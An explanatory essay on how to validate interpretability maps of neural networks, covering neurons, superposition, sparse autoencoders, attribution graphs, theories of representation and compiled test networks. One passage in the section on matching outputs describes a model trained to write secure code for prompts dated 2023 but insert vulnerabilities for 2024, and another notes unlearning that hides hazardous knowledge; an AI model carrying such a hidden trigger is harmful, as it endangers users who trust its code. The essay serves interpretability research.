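# Validating interpretability maps of neural networks

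## What an interpretability map is and what it claims

An interpretability map assigns meanings or functions to the internal parts of a trained neural network and describes how those parts produce the network's behaviour. A map can be as small as one label ("this unit responds to French text") or as large as a diagram of several hundred parts and the connections between them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies networks by measuring and altering their internals, make these maps to predict what a network will do, to change it, or to find out how it reaches its answers.

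An interpretability map of a neural network can't be checked against design drawings, as a description of a gearbox can. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, and that the network's capabilities come out of the training. A map therefore needs another kind of check, and the right one depends on what the map claims.

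### From input to output

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. In a language model, the input numbers represent pieces of text called tokens, and the output numbers give a probability for each possible next token. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights, also called parameters, stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations, which are the numbers each part of the network produces, change with every input.

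Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes their design. For each token position, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Attention heads move information from one position to another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. It expands the list into a larger set of hidden units, applies the nonlinear function to each unit, and projects the result back down to the original size. If h is the residual stream before a layer, attention updates it to h′ = h + Attn(h), and the MLP then updates it to h′ + MLP(h′). These formulas omit a rescaling step.

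Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* outlines how training sets a model's weights. The weights start at random values. The model predicts the next word of some text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answer slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Training scores only the model's output. It doesn't specify what a hidden unit should respond to or record what the unit has come to respond to.

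Researchers who have a neural network's files can read every weight and activation. They can also overwrite activations while the model runs, or copy activations recorded on one prompt into a run on another. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. But, as Quanta Magazine puts it, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation".

### The units that maps use

The smallest unit in common use is the neuron, a hidden unit of an MLP, whose activation is one number. Early researchers tried to label neurons directly but found that some were polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

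The leading explanation became superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where each dimension is one number in its list of activations. A space of d dimensions can hold only d exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could give each feature one of these directions, with some interference between features. Each neuron would then take part in many features. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because polysemanticity can also arise in networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

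If features are spread across neurons, the natural unit of analysis is a direction, which is a fixed pattern of weights over all the activations in a layer. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept it covers corresponds to a direction φ, such that projecting the activations h onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present and adding a multiple of φ to h shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version, every concept works this way, so h is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. The weak version covers only some concepts and has much better support.

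A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions without being given a list of concepts. Its encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z of mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of dictionary entries, one direction for each position in z. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises nonzero values in z in proportion to their size. Neither term depends on what the entries mean, so researchers, or language models they use, label the entries afterwards by looking at the texts on which each one is active.

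Recent work again supports treating neurons as the units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE entries. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong interpretation of the early image models. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though this figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a related model on each run, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

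That result covers one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, with the permitted rise in loss fixed at the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Single neurons may well be easier to label than most researchers thought, but a map of everything that happens on one token still gets bigger as models grow.

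Labels on neurons or directions do not explain how the network gets from input to output, so researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. An attribution graph is a diagram of a circuit for a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to imitate the MLPs' outputs with sparsely active features. The graph has a node for each active feature, input token and likely output, plus nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge's strength is the activation of its source multiplied by the weight linking source to target. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words of the name to features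 that promote its initial. A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

### Five claims behind one label

In an invented example, a researcher finds a hidden unit, U, in the middle layers of a language model and writes "U represents that this text is in French" on the map. Theories of representation differ on what that sentence means, but even setting that aside, it could stand for at least five claims.

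| Claim | In the case of U | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The activations in U's layer reveal whether the text is French | A probe, meaning a simple model trained to read the property from activations, that succeeds on fresh texts |
| The part responds to the property | U is active on French text and quiet on other text | Readings on texts that separate French from its usual companions: French without accents, Spanish, English articles about Paris |
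| The network uses the part | U's activation affects what the model writes | Interventions on U, compared with similar edits that carry no information about language |
| The parts carry out a stated algorithm | Earlier units detect common French words, U pools their signals, later units favour French words | Interventions on each step, with the results predicted beforehand |
| Nothing important is missing | The model has no other significant route to writing French | A measurement of how much of the behaviour the mapped parts produce alone, and a search for inputs where they fail |

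Almost any layer close to the input will contain the information that a text is French, because the words themselves are French. Later layers may not use that information. A probe may also succeed by combining hundreds of units, even if no single unit tracks the language.

A unit's response to a property does not show what the unit contributes to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. They also found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, so some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs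 may still have a coherent effect on the output.

To show use, a researcher has to change something. If setting U to zero makes the model's French worse, that is some evidence, but damaging any highly active unit might make all of the model's writing worse. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) summarises the problem as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". Models in the study answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, which raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models' later explanations drew on this cue internally. In the most promising case, a recovered direction tracked the cue closely (R² of 0.95), and edits along it had a larger effect than edits along a random direction of matched geometry. However, a direction fitted in the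 same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on information about the cue.

An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate, so U could matter in normal running even if removing it changes nothing. Researchers can also make the reverse error of treating a sufficient cause as a necessary one. Forcing U to a high value might make the model write French even though it ordinarily does so through another path. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list inferring necessity from sufficiency, and inferring that a model uses information because it can be decoded, among the field's common gaps between evidence and claim.

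A proposed algorithm makes more specific predictions than the claim that U matters. Suppose the model continues "The mouse ate the" with "cheese". If U carries only the language, giving U the value it had on a French text should produce "fromage", the French word for cheese. If the model writes a French word for something else, the proposed algorithm is wrong, even though the test has confirmed that the network uses U. The algorithm's earlier steps need separate tests. For example, overwriting the units that detect common French words should lower U.

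U could pass all of these tests and still be only one of several ways the network recognises French. Another group of units might recognise it by word order and take over when the common words are absent. Completeness also depends on the map's stated scope, which may include short news texts but not poetry. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge one such limit in their attribution graphs, which hold the attention patterns fixed. The graphs therefore trace the information that moves between positions but don't explain why the model moved it.

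Published work often blurs these claims. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as saying more than the evidence supports. They judged the strength of each claim largely by its verb, and researchers may write "encodes" merely out of habit, so the figure is a better measure of loose wording than of error. Loose wording is still a problem because readers cannot tell which test the map has passed.

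### Accurate, understandable and useful maps

A map is accurate, or faithful, to the extent that it matches the computation the network performs. It is understandable if people can read it and reason with it, and useful if it helps them do something better than they could without it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. This definition links the three qualities, but in practice a map can easily have some of them without the others.

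A full list of a model's weights and operations describes the model exactly, but nobody can follow it. Attribution graphs are easier to follow but still difficult, because even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Now suppose that U actually responds to accented letters. The label "French" is then easy to understand but wrong. It could still be useful, because a company could use U's activation to send French emails to French-speaking staff, and the system would work until customers began writing without accents. A neuron can work as a detector even if nobody knows what the network does with it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than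 the neurons.

An accurate map is not necessarily useful. Barez and colleagues note that even a causally validated mechanism may not give reliable control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate when the mechanism is changed.

This distinction now matters in practice. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them, now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its priorities, monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, need different evidence. A record of hits and false alarms on new cases can justify relying on a monitor, but an explanation of why a model did something must be accurate about what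 the network used.

### Why matching outputs is not enough

An obvious test of a map is to build a simplified model from it and compare that model's outputs with the original's. One problem is that the two models may differ on inputs the test leaves out. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simplified model that always wrote secure code would match the original on every 2023 prompt. Testing more varied prompts could in principle reveal the difference.

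Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently, so comparing outputs cannot establish how a network computes its answer, however many inputs are tested. A two-layer linear network, y = W₂W₁x, with hidden activations h = W₁x, is a simple example. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations to Qh but leaves the output the same, because the two changes cancel. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full set of weights that solve a task in such networks. To show how much the hidden representations can vary, they chose a solution in which the representations of the task's items form the shape of an elephant.

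Some conditions narrow the range of hidden representations that can produce the same outputs. Braun and colleagues show that if the weights are as small as the task allows, the pattern of similarities between inputs in the hidden layer is fixed, but the layer can still rotate, so the activation of any single unit is not. In a transformer's MLP, an arbitrary rotation of the hidden layer would change the output because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. No such function fixes the axes of the residual stream.

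Trained language models also differ internally. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs of one model that differed only in their random seed. It looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer to a particular task. A set counts as carrying the answer if copying its activations from one prompt into another makes the model give the first prompt's answer at least 90% of the time. One run, with 99% task accuracy, needed a single head, and another, with 97%, needed five.

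When Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for it, the top prediction matches the original model's on about half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that force every output to match exactly. They acknowledge that this match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism. To check the mechanism, they perturb features and compare how the original and the substitute respond.

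A network's outputs can also mislead us about what it contains. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget hazardous material, and they are judged successful when the model answers test questions about it incorrectly. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they examined appear to hide the knowledge without removing it.

Looking inside a network can quickly answer some questions that no amount of behavioural testing can. He and colleagues constructed two small networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, that respond identically to every input at a chosen delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay gives no evidence about which network is which, however many trials there are. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is in about 17 trials.

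## Stating what a part of the network represents

The claim "unit U represents that this text is in French" connects a state inside the network with something outside it. Philosophers call the inner state the vehicle and what it represents the content. A researcher can get either one wrong. The vehicle might be a direction across two hundred units, of which U is the easiest to notice. Or U might be the right vehicle but represent accented letters rather than French.

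### Vehicle and content

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for what that part represents, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. "We found a French feature" could therefore mean that someone located a particular direction, or only that the model can tell French from other languages. These claims answer separate research questions. It helps to use "feature" only for the part of the network and "content" for what it represents.

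Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats the vehicle as the whole pattern of activations that a part produces across the inputs of a task, not a single activation. We learn nothing from U having the value 3.7 on one text until we know its values on other texts. One pattern can also have several contents. For example, the activations in U's layer may carry information about both a text's language and its formality, so an edit meant to change the language may also affect the formality.

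The word "representation" is also ambiguous. In machine learning, any intermediate activation counts as a representation, so U represents something regardless of what it does. Harding uses the narrower sense common in cognitive science, in which a representation helps explain behaviour. For example, if the network had not represented the text as French, it would not have continued in French. Labels on an interpretability map usually suggest this narrower sense, and supporting them therefore takes more evidence.

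### What fixes the content

A theory of representation would explain what makes a part of a network represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The philosopher Nicholas Shea writes that there is no strong consensus about the nature of representation. Three families of theory matter most for neural networks, and they differ on which evidence is relevant to what a part represents.

According to informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about a property. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that these theories explain why probes are relevant to representation, since a successful probe shows that the state carries the information. But a state carries information about too many things. U's activation may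 go up with French text, with accented letters, with the word "le" and with text from French websites. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) traces this problem to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A brain state that dogs trigger also correlates with the light that dogs reflect and with the image on the retina, and correlation alone cannot determine which of these the state represents.

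Functional theories, also called teleosemantic theories, add a condition about a state's history. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because indicating it led to success in the past. In classical versions, such as Ruth Millikan's, this history is evolutionary. For a network, the natural substitute is training. U represents French if responding to French helped the model predict words and training strengthened the response for that reason. Relevant evidence would include how U developed during training and which later parts of the network depend on it.

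The best-known objection to a strict functional theory of content is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Swampman has a person's internal organisation but no history, so on this theory its states have no content. The equivalent for a network would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights. It would be odd if every label on the map were true of the trained model and false of the identical file. Landau and Keren report Shea's reply that Swampman would start without settled content and acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. Learning can then supply functions without evolution, so the theory can apply to neural networks. But Harding notes that a language model's pre-training and fine-tuning have different objectives, and that people then use the model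 for tasks it was not trained on.

According to structural theories, a state represents things the way a street map represents streets, through relations among its parts that match relations among the things. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that gives evidence of this kind of representation. They showed a language model sixty colour codes paired with colour names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when they had shuffled the pairs. They then rotated the colour space, so that every code had the wrong name but the colours kept their positions relative to each other. The model scored 36%. Memorised pairs can't explain that result, and Yetman's explanation is that the model had learned the structure of the colour space.

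A difficulty for structural theories is that any set of activations has some structure, and that structure will resemble many things. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the dimensions along which a medium can vary from those to which the system's operations are sensitive, and a researcher can easily find a match in dimensions that don't affect the network's operations. Artiga (2026) observes that the idea of structural representation is meant to pick out processes that are hard to explain without representations, so a match that explains no behaviour does not serve that purpose.

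Landau and Keren apply the point to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that large models converge on a shared picture of reality. Its supporters show that different models arrange the same inputs in similar ways, but this doesn't establish what any state in those models represents. The similarity may also be overstated, because larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some local ones remained.

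### Three levels of claim

Researchers can often avoid choosing between these theories by saying how strong a claim they are making. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of strength in *Use and usability*.

At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, so heart rate represents excitement, and every layer of a network represents the input. This is enough for studying the mathematical properties of activations, but it doesn't narrow down what a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture, and at Level 1 it represents all of these. Level 1 also provides no way to identify errors.

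At Level 2, the information must be usable, meaning that it bears on the system's goals, is in a format that later parts could read, or both. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only a very complicated decoder could extract it. A linear decoder can extract it from a later area of the visual system, so neuroscientists say that this area represents the object. Whether a part meets this standard depends on the assumed reader, just as an encrypted file represents its original contents only to someone with the key. Level 2 does not settle which tasks and decoders to assume, or whether the system reads the information at all.

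At Level 3, the state must affect later processing or behaviour. When a person judges the overall direction of a cloud of moving dots, many states in their brain carry information about the directions of individual dots, but only the states that influence the judgement represent direction at Level 3. Meeting this requirement doesn't settle what a state represents. Researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the frog's strike at prey, but they still disagree about whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes states that will matter only later, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound but doesn't yet understand.

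Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, and a Level 1 study may be the right choice for a particular question. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers placed their own thinking at a higher level than their publications, and nobody placed it lower. A researcher who writes "U represents French" based on a probe has evidence for Level 1, or for Level 2 if the probe is a plausible stand-in for the layers above U, but many readers will assume Level 3.

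### How a state can be wrong

Suppose U is highly active on an English restaurant menu that lists coq au vin and crème brûlée. We would normally say that U misrepresents the menu as French, but we can't if U represents whatever activates it. Its content would then be "French text, or English menus with French dishes", which fits the menu. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, in which each apparent error just makes the content broader. For example, if a horse in bad light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, the state might represent "dog, or horse in bad light".

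According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that a text is French only if the text is French. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that misrepresentation would be impossible if representing something always required carrying information in this sense. Statistical measures allow exceptions, because a correlation can be imperfect, but they don't distinguish exceptions that are errors from those that are part of what the state represents.

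This matters for validation because if researchers widen a label to include every counterexample, it cannot fail a test, so something besides the triggers has to determine what counts as an error. Baker and colleagues describe how a task can determine this. If the task is to recognise people and the face area of a person's brain responds to an electrical outlet, the response is an error. Effects on behaviour can also determine what counts as an error. A person wearing prism glasses, which shift or flip the visual scene, still receives nearly all the information about where a cup is but reaches to the wrong side of it, as though the cup were elsewhere. Similarly, U's response to the menu is an error if it causes the model to continue in French when it should have continued in English.

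### Harding's criteria as tests

Harding proposes three criteria for representation in a language model and turns each into an experiment. The experiments use a network that performs a task on a set of inputs, and a score for how good each output is. The network's earlier layers turn an input s into activations h(s), and its later layers turn h(s) into an output. Z is a property of the input, such as whether the text is French.

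The information criterion is that the activations carry information about Z. To test it, train a probe on some of the inputs and measure its loss on others. A low loss is sufficient because

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L,

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, and L is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss. If half the texts are French, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the language. An unsuccessful probe shows much less, since a better one might succeed.

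The use criterion is that the network uses this information to perform the task. Harding's test changes h(s) so that probes for Z become less certain, while probes for other properties keep making nearly the same predictions. In principle, this must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for how later layers read Z. If the output then gets worse "in an expected way", the network was using the information. For example, suppose a model gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model used that information. If the edit instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output may be worse, but the edit has evidently disturbed tense.

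The misrepresentation criterion is that the activations could, at least in principle, represent Z incorrectly. In Harding's hypothetical case, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activations so that the probes' predictions move towards the true label, "noun", again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the result supports the researcher's explanation. Copying in activations from a sentence where "waltzes" is plainly a noun would be a slightly different test, because it assumes that BERT represented that sentence correctly.

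No experiment can check every plausible probe or hold every other property constant, so in practice experiments only approximate these tests. Harding accepts this and says that how much evidence is enough depends on the researcher's purposes. Harding also intends the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, and they do little to settle exactly what a part of the network represents.

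Yetman accepts conditions close to information and use but rejects misrepresentation as a criterion. A map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else still works for a driver who stays on the highways. A perfectly accurate map will reliably mislead someone who holds it the wrong way round. So whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain why its user succeeds or fails. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets criteria for beliefs in particular, also treats Harding's misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes.

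This is a reasonable objection to a definition of representation, but a researcher testing a label still needs to say which responses would be errors. It therefore seems worth requiring claims about what a state represents to specify what would count as misrepresentation, even if a state can represent something without being able to misrepresent it.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to one task. Someone's map of Toronto should help explain every trip they take across the city, not only the walk from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. A researcher can begin with one task and treat each further task as another test. If U's supposed content explains the model's behaviour in translation but not in summarising, the researcher should narrow the label's scope.

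### Cat faces, car fronts and V shapes

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded to both cat faces and car fronts. Researchers who thought it represented two unrelated things looked for something that cats and cars share. *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of "sleekness", which should make the neuron respond to snakes and ferrets too. According to that account, researchers ran experiments of this kind and found that only cats and cars activated the neuron.

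Cammarata, a co-author of the paper that made the example famous, now thinks it was misread and that the neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports that fox faces, flames and jets of water also activate it strongly, while rounded shapes suppress it. 高's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026) attributes the new reading to two changes of method. The older method generated an artificial image that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training set contained so many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur tended to appear in these images. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the network. They also looked at what drove the neuron's activation furthest below zero.

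The sleekness test ruled out sleekness but not the V shape, because a search for a shared property can reject only the properties that somebody thought to try. The two accounts also conflict on the facts, because flames cannot activate the neuron if only cats and cars do. The accounts may be based on different thresholds for what counts as activation. Finding out requires testing the neuron on images for which they predict different responses and reporting the whole range of activations.

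| Image | Prediction if the content is "cat face or car front" | Prediction if the content is "V opening outwards" |
|---|---|---|
| Round-faced cat with folded ears | High | Low or negative |
| Car with a rounded front | High | Low or negative |
| Fountain spraying in a V | Low | High |
| Two pencil lines forming a V | Low | High |

The pencil lines are the weakest of these tests, since a network trained on photographs may handle a drawing strangely. The tests might also show that the neuron responds to V shapes only when they come with fur or metal, in which case neither label is right.

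The neuron's connections provide separate evidence. If it detects a V, its main inputs should come from units that respond to slanted edges in the right positions. If it has two contents, some inputs should come from detectors for eyes or whiskers and others from detectors for windscreens or headlights. A researcher can also change the neuron's activation and see which image classes become more likely. The neuron may respond to any V while later layers use it only as evidence for cats and cars. An informational theory would then favour "V shape", and a functional theory based on how later layers use the signal might favour "cat or car". What triggers Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron similarly differs from what it contributes. In such cases, reporting both facts is better than forcing them into one label.

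Cammarata's strongest argument from use concerns a related example, in which a car signal seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had interpreted this as the network storing the car signal among unrelated neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now objects that no later neuron uses that combination. In Cammarata's account, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, and pass this on to the circuits for both cars and dogs. The storage interpretation requires later neurons that recover the car signal, so their absence is better evidence against it than any number of similar-looking images.

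Even all this evidence may not determine exactly what the neuron represents. "V-shaped object" and "V-shaped outline in the image" will coincide in almost every photograph, much as "frog food" and "small moving object" coincide in a pond, so training would have done little to separate them. Harding allows that if researchers cannot change the information about one property without changing the information about another, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. If two descriptions lead to the same prediction for every input and intervention within the map's scope, no experiment can distinguish them, and the map's users lose nothing if it lists both. Images of round-faced cats, however, can distinguish "cat or car" from "V shape". Researchers should try images that separate two readings before they call the content indeterminate.

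### Whether validation must wait for a theory of content

Landau and Keren come close to saying that nobody can validate a strong claim about content until philosophers agree on what fixes content. They argue that correlation and similarity between models can't show what the models represent, and that anyone who makes a strong claim must explain what can. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that conclusions about content depend on theoretical assumptions about the system's goals, even at Level 3. For example, whether U's response to the menu is an error depends on U's function, which more precise measurements of U won't settle. The response may be useful if U's function is to help predict the next word, since it makes "brûlée" more likely after "crème", but it is an error if U's function is to identify the language of the text.

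Researchers have made progress without an agreed theory of representation. Williams and colleagues describe studies that used probes to test whether a language model's activations reflect the truth of a statement. The studies presented their results as evidence about the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes generalised badly, and argued that a state must also guide behaviour in the right way to count as a belief. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the first criticism and ran interventions to address the second. Nobody had to settle what belief is before doing this work. Baker and colleagues add that it matters much less which states really are representations once there are several legitimate notions of representation, each suited to different research.

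Stated criteria seem to be enough for most labels on an interpretability map, because rival labels usually predict different results. They are not enough to get from "this direction tracks truth and affects the output" to "the model believes this", or from similar activations to a shared picture of reality. Nor are they free of theory, since the choice of task, of probe and of what counts as an error all reflect a view about the part's function. The remedy is to write those choices down. For the invented unit U, a full claim might read:

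> In emails and news articles of at least fifty words, U's activation is above 2 on French text and below 1 on English, Spanish and Italian text, with or without accents. An edit that lowers U but leaves probe outputs for topic and formality unchanged makes French words less likely and words with the same meaning in another language more likely. An activation above 2 on a text that is not mainly French is an error.

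This version names the vehicle, the content, the range of texts, the expected effect and the errors. Accent-free French that doesn't activate U would count against it, and so would an edit that makes the model's writing worse in every language. Two researchers with different theories of content could disagree about what "represents" means and still agree on whether U passed these tests.

### When features are the wrong unit

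All of these tests assume that the network's computation has parts that represent something. The strong feature hypothesis is the more general claim that a network's activations consist entirely of features with definite contents, and that its computation consists of operations on those features. Well-supported labels, including those from the 2026 neuron audits by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues, are evidence that many parts of a network have a describable role, but they don't show that everything the network does consists of operations on such features.

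The number of features depends on how finely researchers divide the network. A larger SAE often splits what a smaller one treated as a single feature into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues argue that this looks like a failure only if a network has one true list of features. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the correct level, and similarly, one division of a network might be best for controlling its output and another for detecting deception. In an experiment described by DeepTech深科技, the network's own divisions changed when Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model. Instead of neurons for curves at particular angles, the smaller layer developed neurons for broader patterns such as continuous curves and closed rings. Even if several divisions are good, one that predicts nothing is not useful for any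 purpose.

A more serious possibility is that some states have no separate contents at all. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition, including "compositional representation without features". Spelling is a rough analogy. The letter C helps to write "cat" and "cloud", but it doesn't stand for anything that cats and clouds have in common. Someone who looked for a shared meaning in words containing C might well come up with one, and a language model asked to label a neuron could make the same mistake. A labelling procedure therefore needs to allow "no single content" as an answer.

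Some regularities in a model's behaviour may also not be represented by any internal state. A model might write shorter sentences in French than in English because of small differences across thousands of weights, with no state anywhere that stands for sentence length. A perfect list of the model's features would omit this tendency. Baker and colleagues raise the related possibility that some of the brain's abilities emerge from activity spread widely over space and time. A description of such an ability would have to cover a pattern of change, which a label on one state would miss.

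The most radical view is that it is always misleading to describe networks as representing things. Harding allows that this may be so, and that only the numerical operations and the overall relation between inputs and outputs explain anything. Yetman argues against a specific alternative, that language models look up stored responses, using Othello-GPT, a small model trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible game tree and then tested it on ordinary games. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, which it could hardly do by retrieving games it had seen. Yetman acknowledges that results like this don't always prove that a model uses representations. They also don't identify which internal states would carry those representations.

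Yetman borrows an example from Shea that suggests when a content label is useful. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points. If we suppose that it represents the feeder's location, one explanation covers all the routes, whereas an account in terms of nerves and muscles needs a separate explanation for each. A label on a neuron should likewise let us predict responses across many inputs that would otherwise need separate explanations.

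Some neurons only partly meet this standard. Cammarata describes one that detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then began responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. Each step makes sense in hindsight, but nobody could have used the label "iy and its offshoots" to predict the next one. An accurate entry for this neuron would list the known branches, give the share of its strong activations that they cover, and leave the rest unlabelled.

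## Checking the method on known answers and random controls

A precise label can still be an artefact of the method that produced it. Before trusting a method's map of an unfamiliar network, researchers can check the method in two ways. They can apply it to a system they already understand, as neuroscientists once did with a microprocessor, and see whether it recovers the known structure. They can also apply it where there is nothing to find, such as a network with random weights, and see whether it still reports a finding. Both checks are necessary, because a method that always reports a finding can pass the first.

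### Networks compiled from programs

The most direct way to get a network with a known algorithm is to write the algorithm and turn it into weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations on each position separately become MLPs, and operations that select positions and average their values become attention heads. The compiler works out which values each variable can take, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, assigns the operations to layers and writes the weight matrices.

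One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 numbers, 12 of which hold the input. An MLP sets another number, is_x, to 1 wherever the token is "x". An attention head then averages is_x over the positions so far and writes the result into the last number. On the input "xacx" the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A probe for "this token is x" would succeed on is_x, but also on the input numbers that mark the token's identity. Because the program is known, a researcher can check whether a method reports that the head averages is_x.

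Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used compiled networks to train and score a model that predicts a network's program from its weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs gave the same outputs as the originals. Many of its programs therefore behaved correctly but differed from the original code. Some of these differences may be trivial, but finding them requires the original program.

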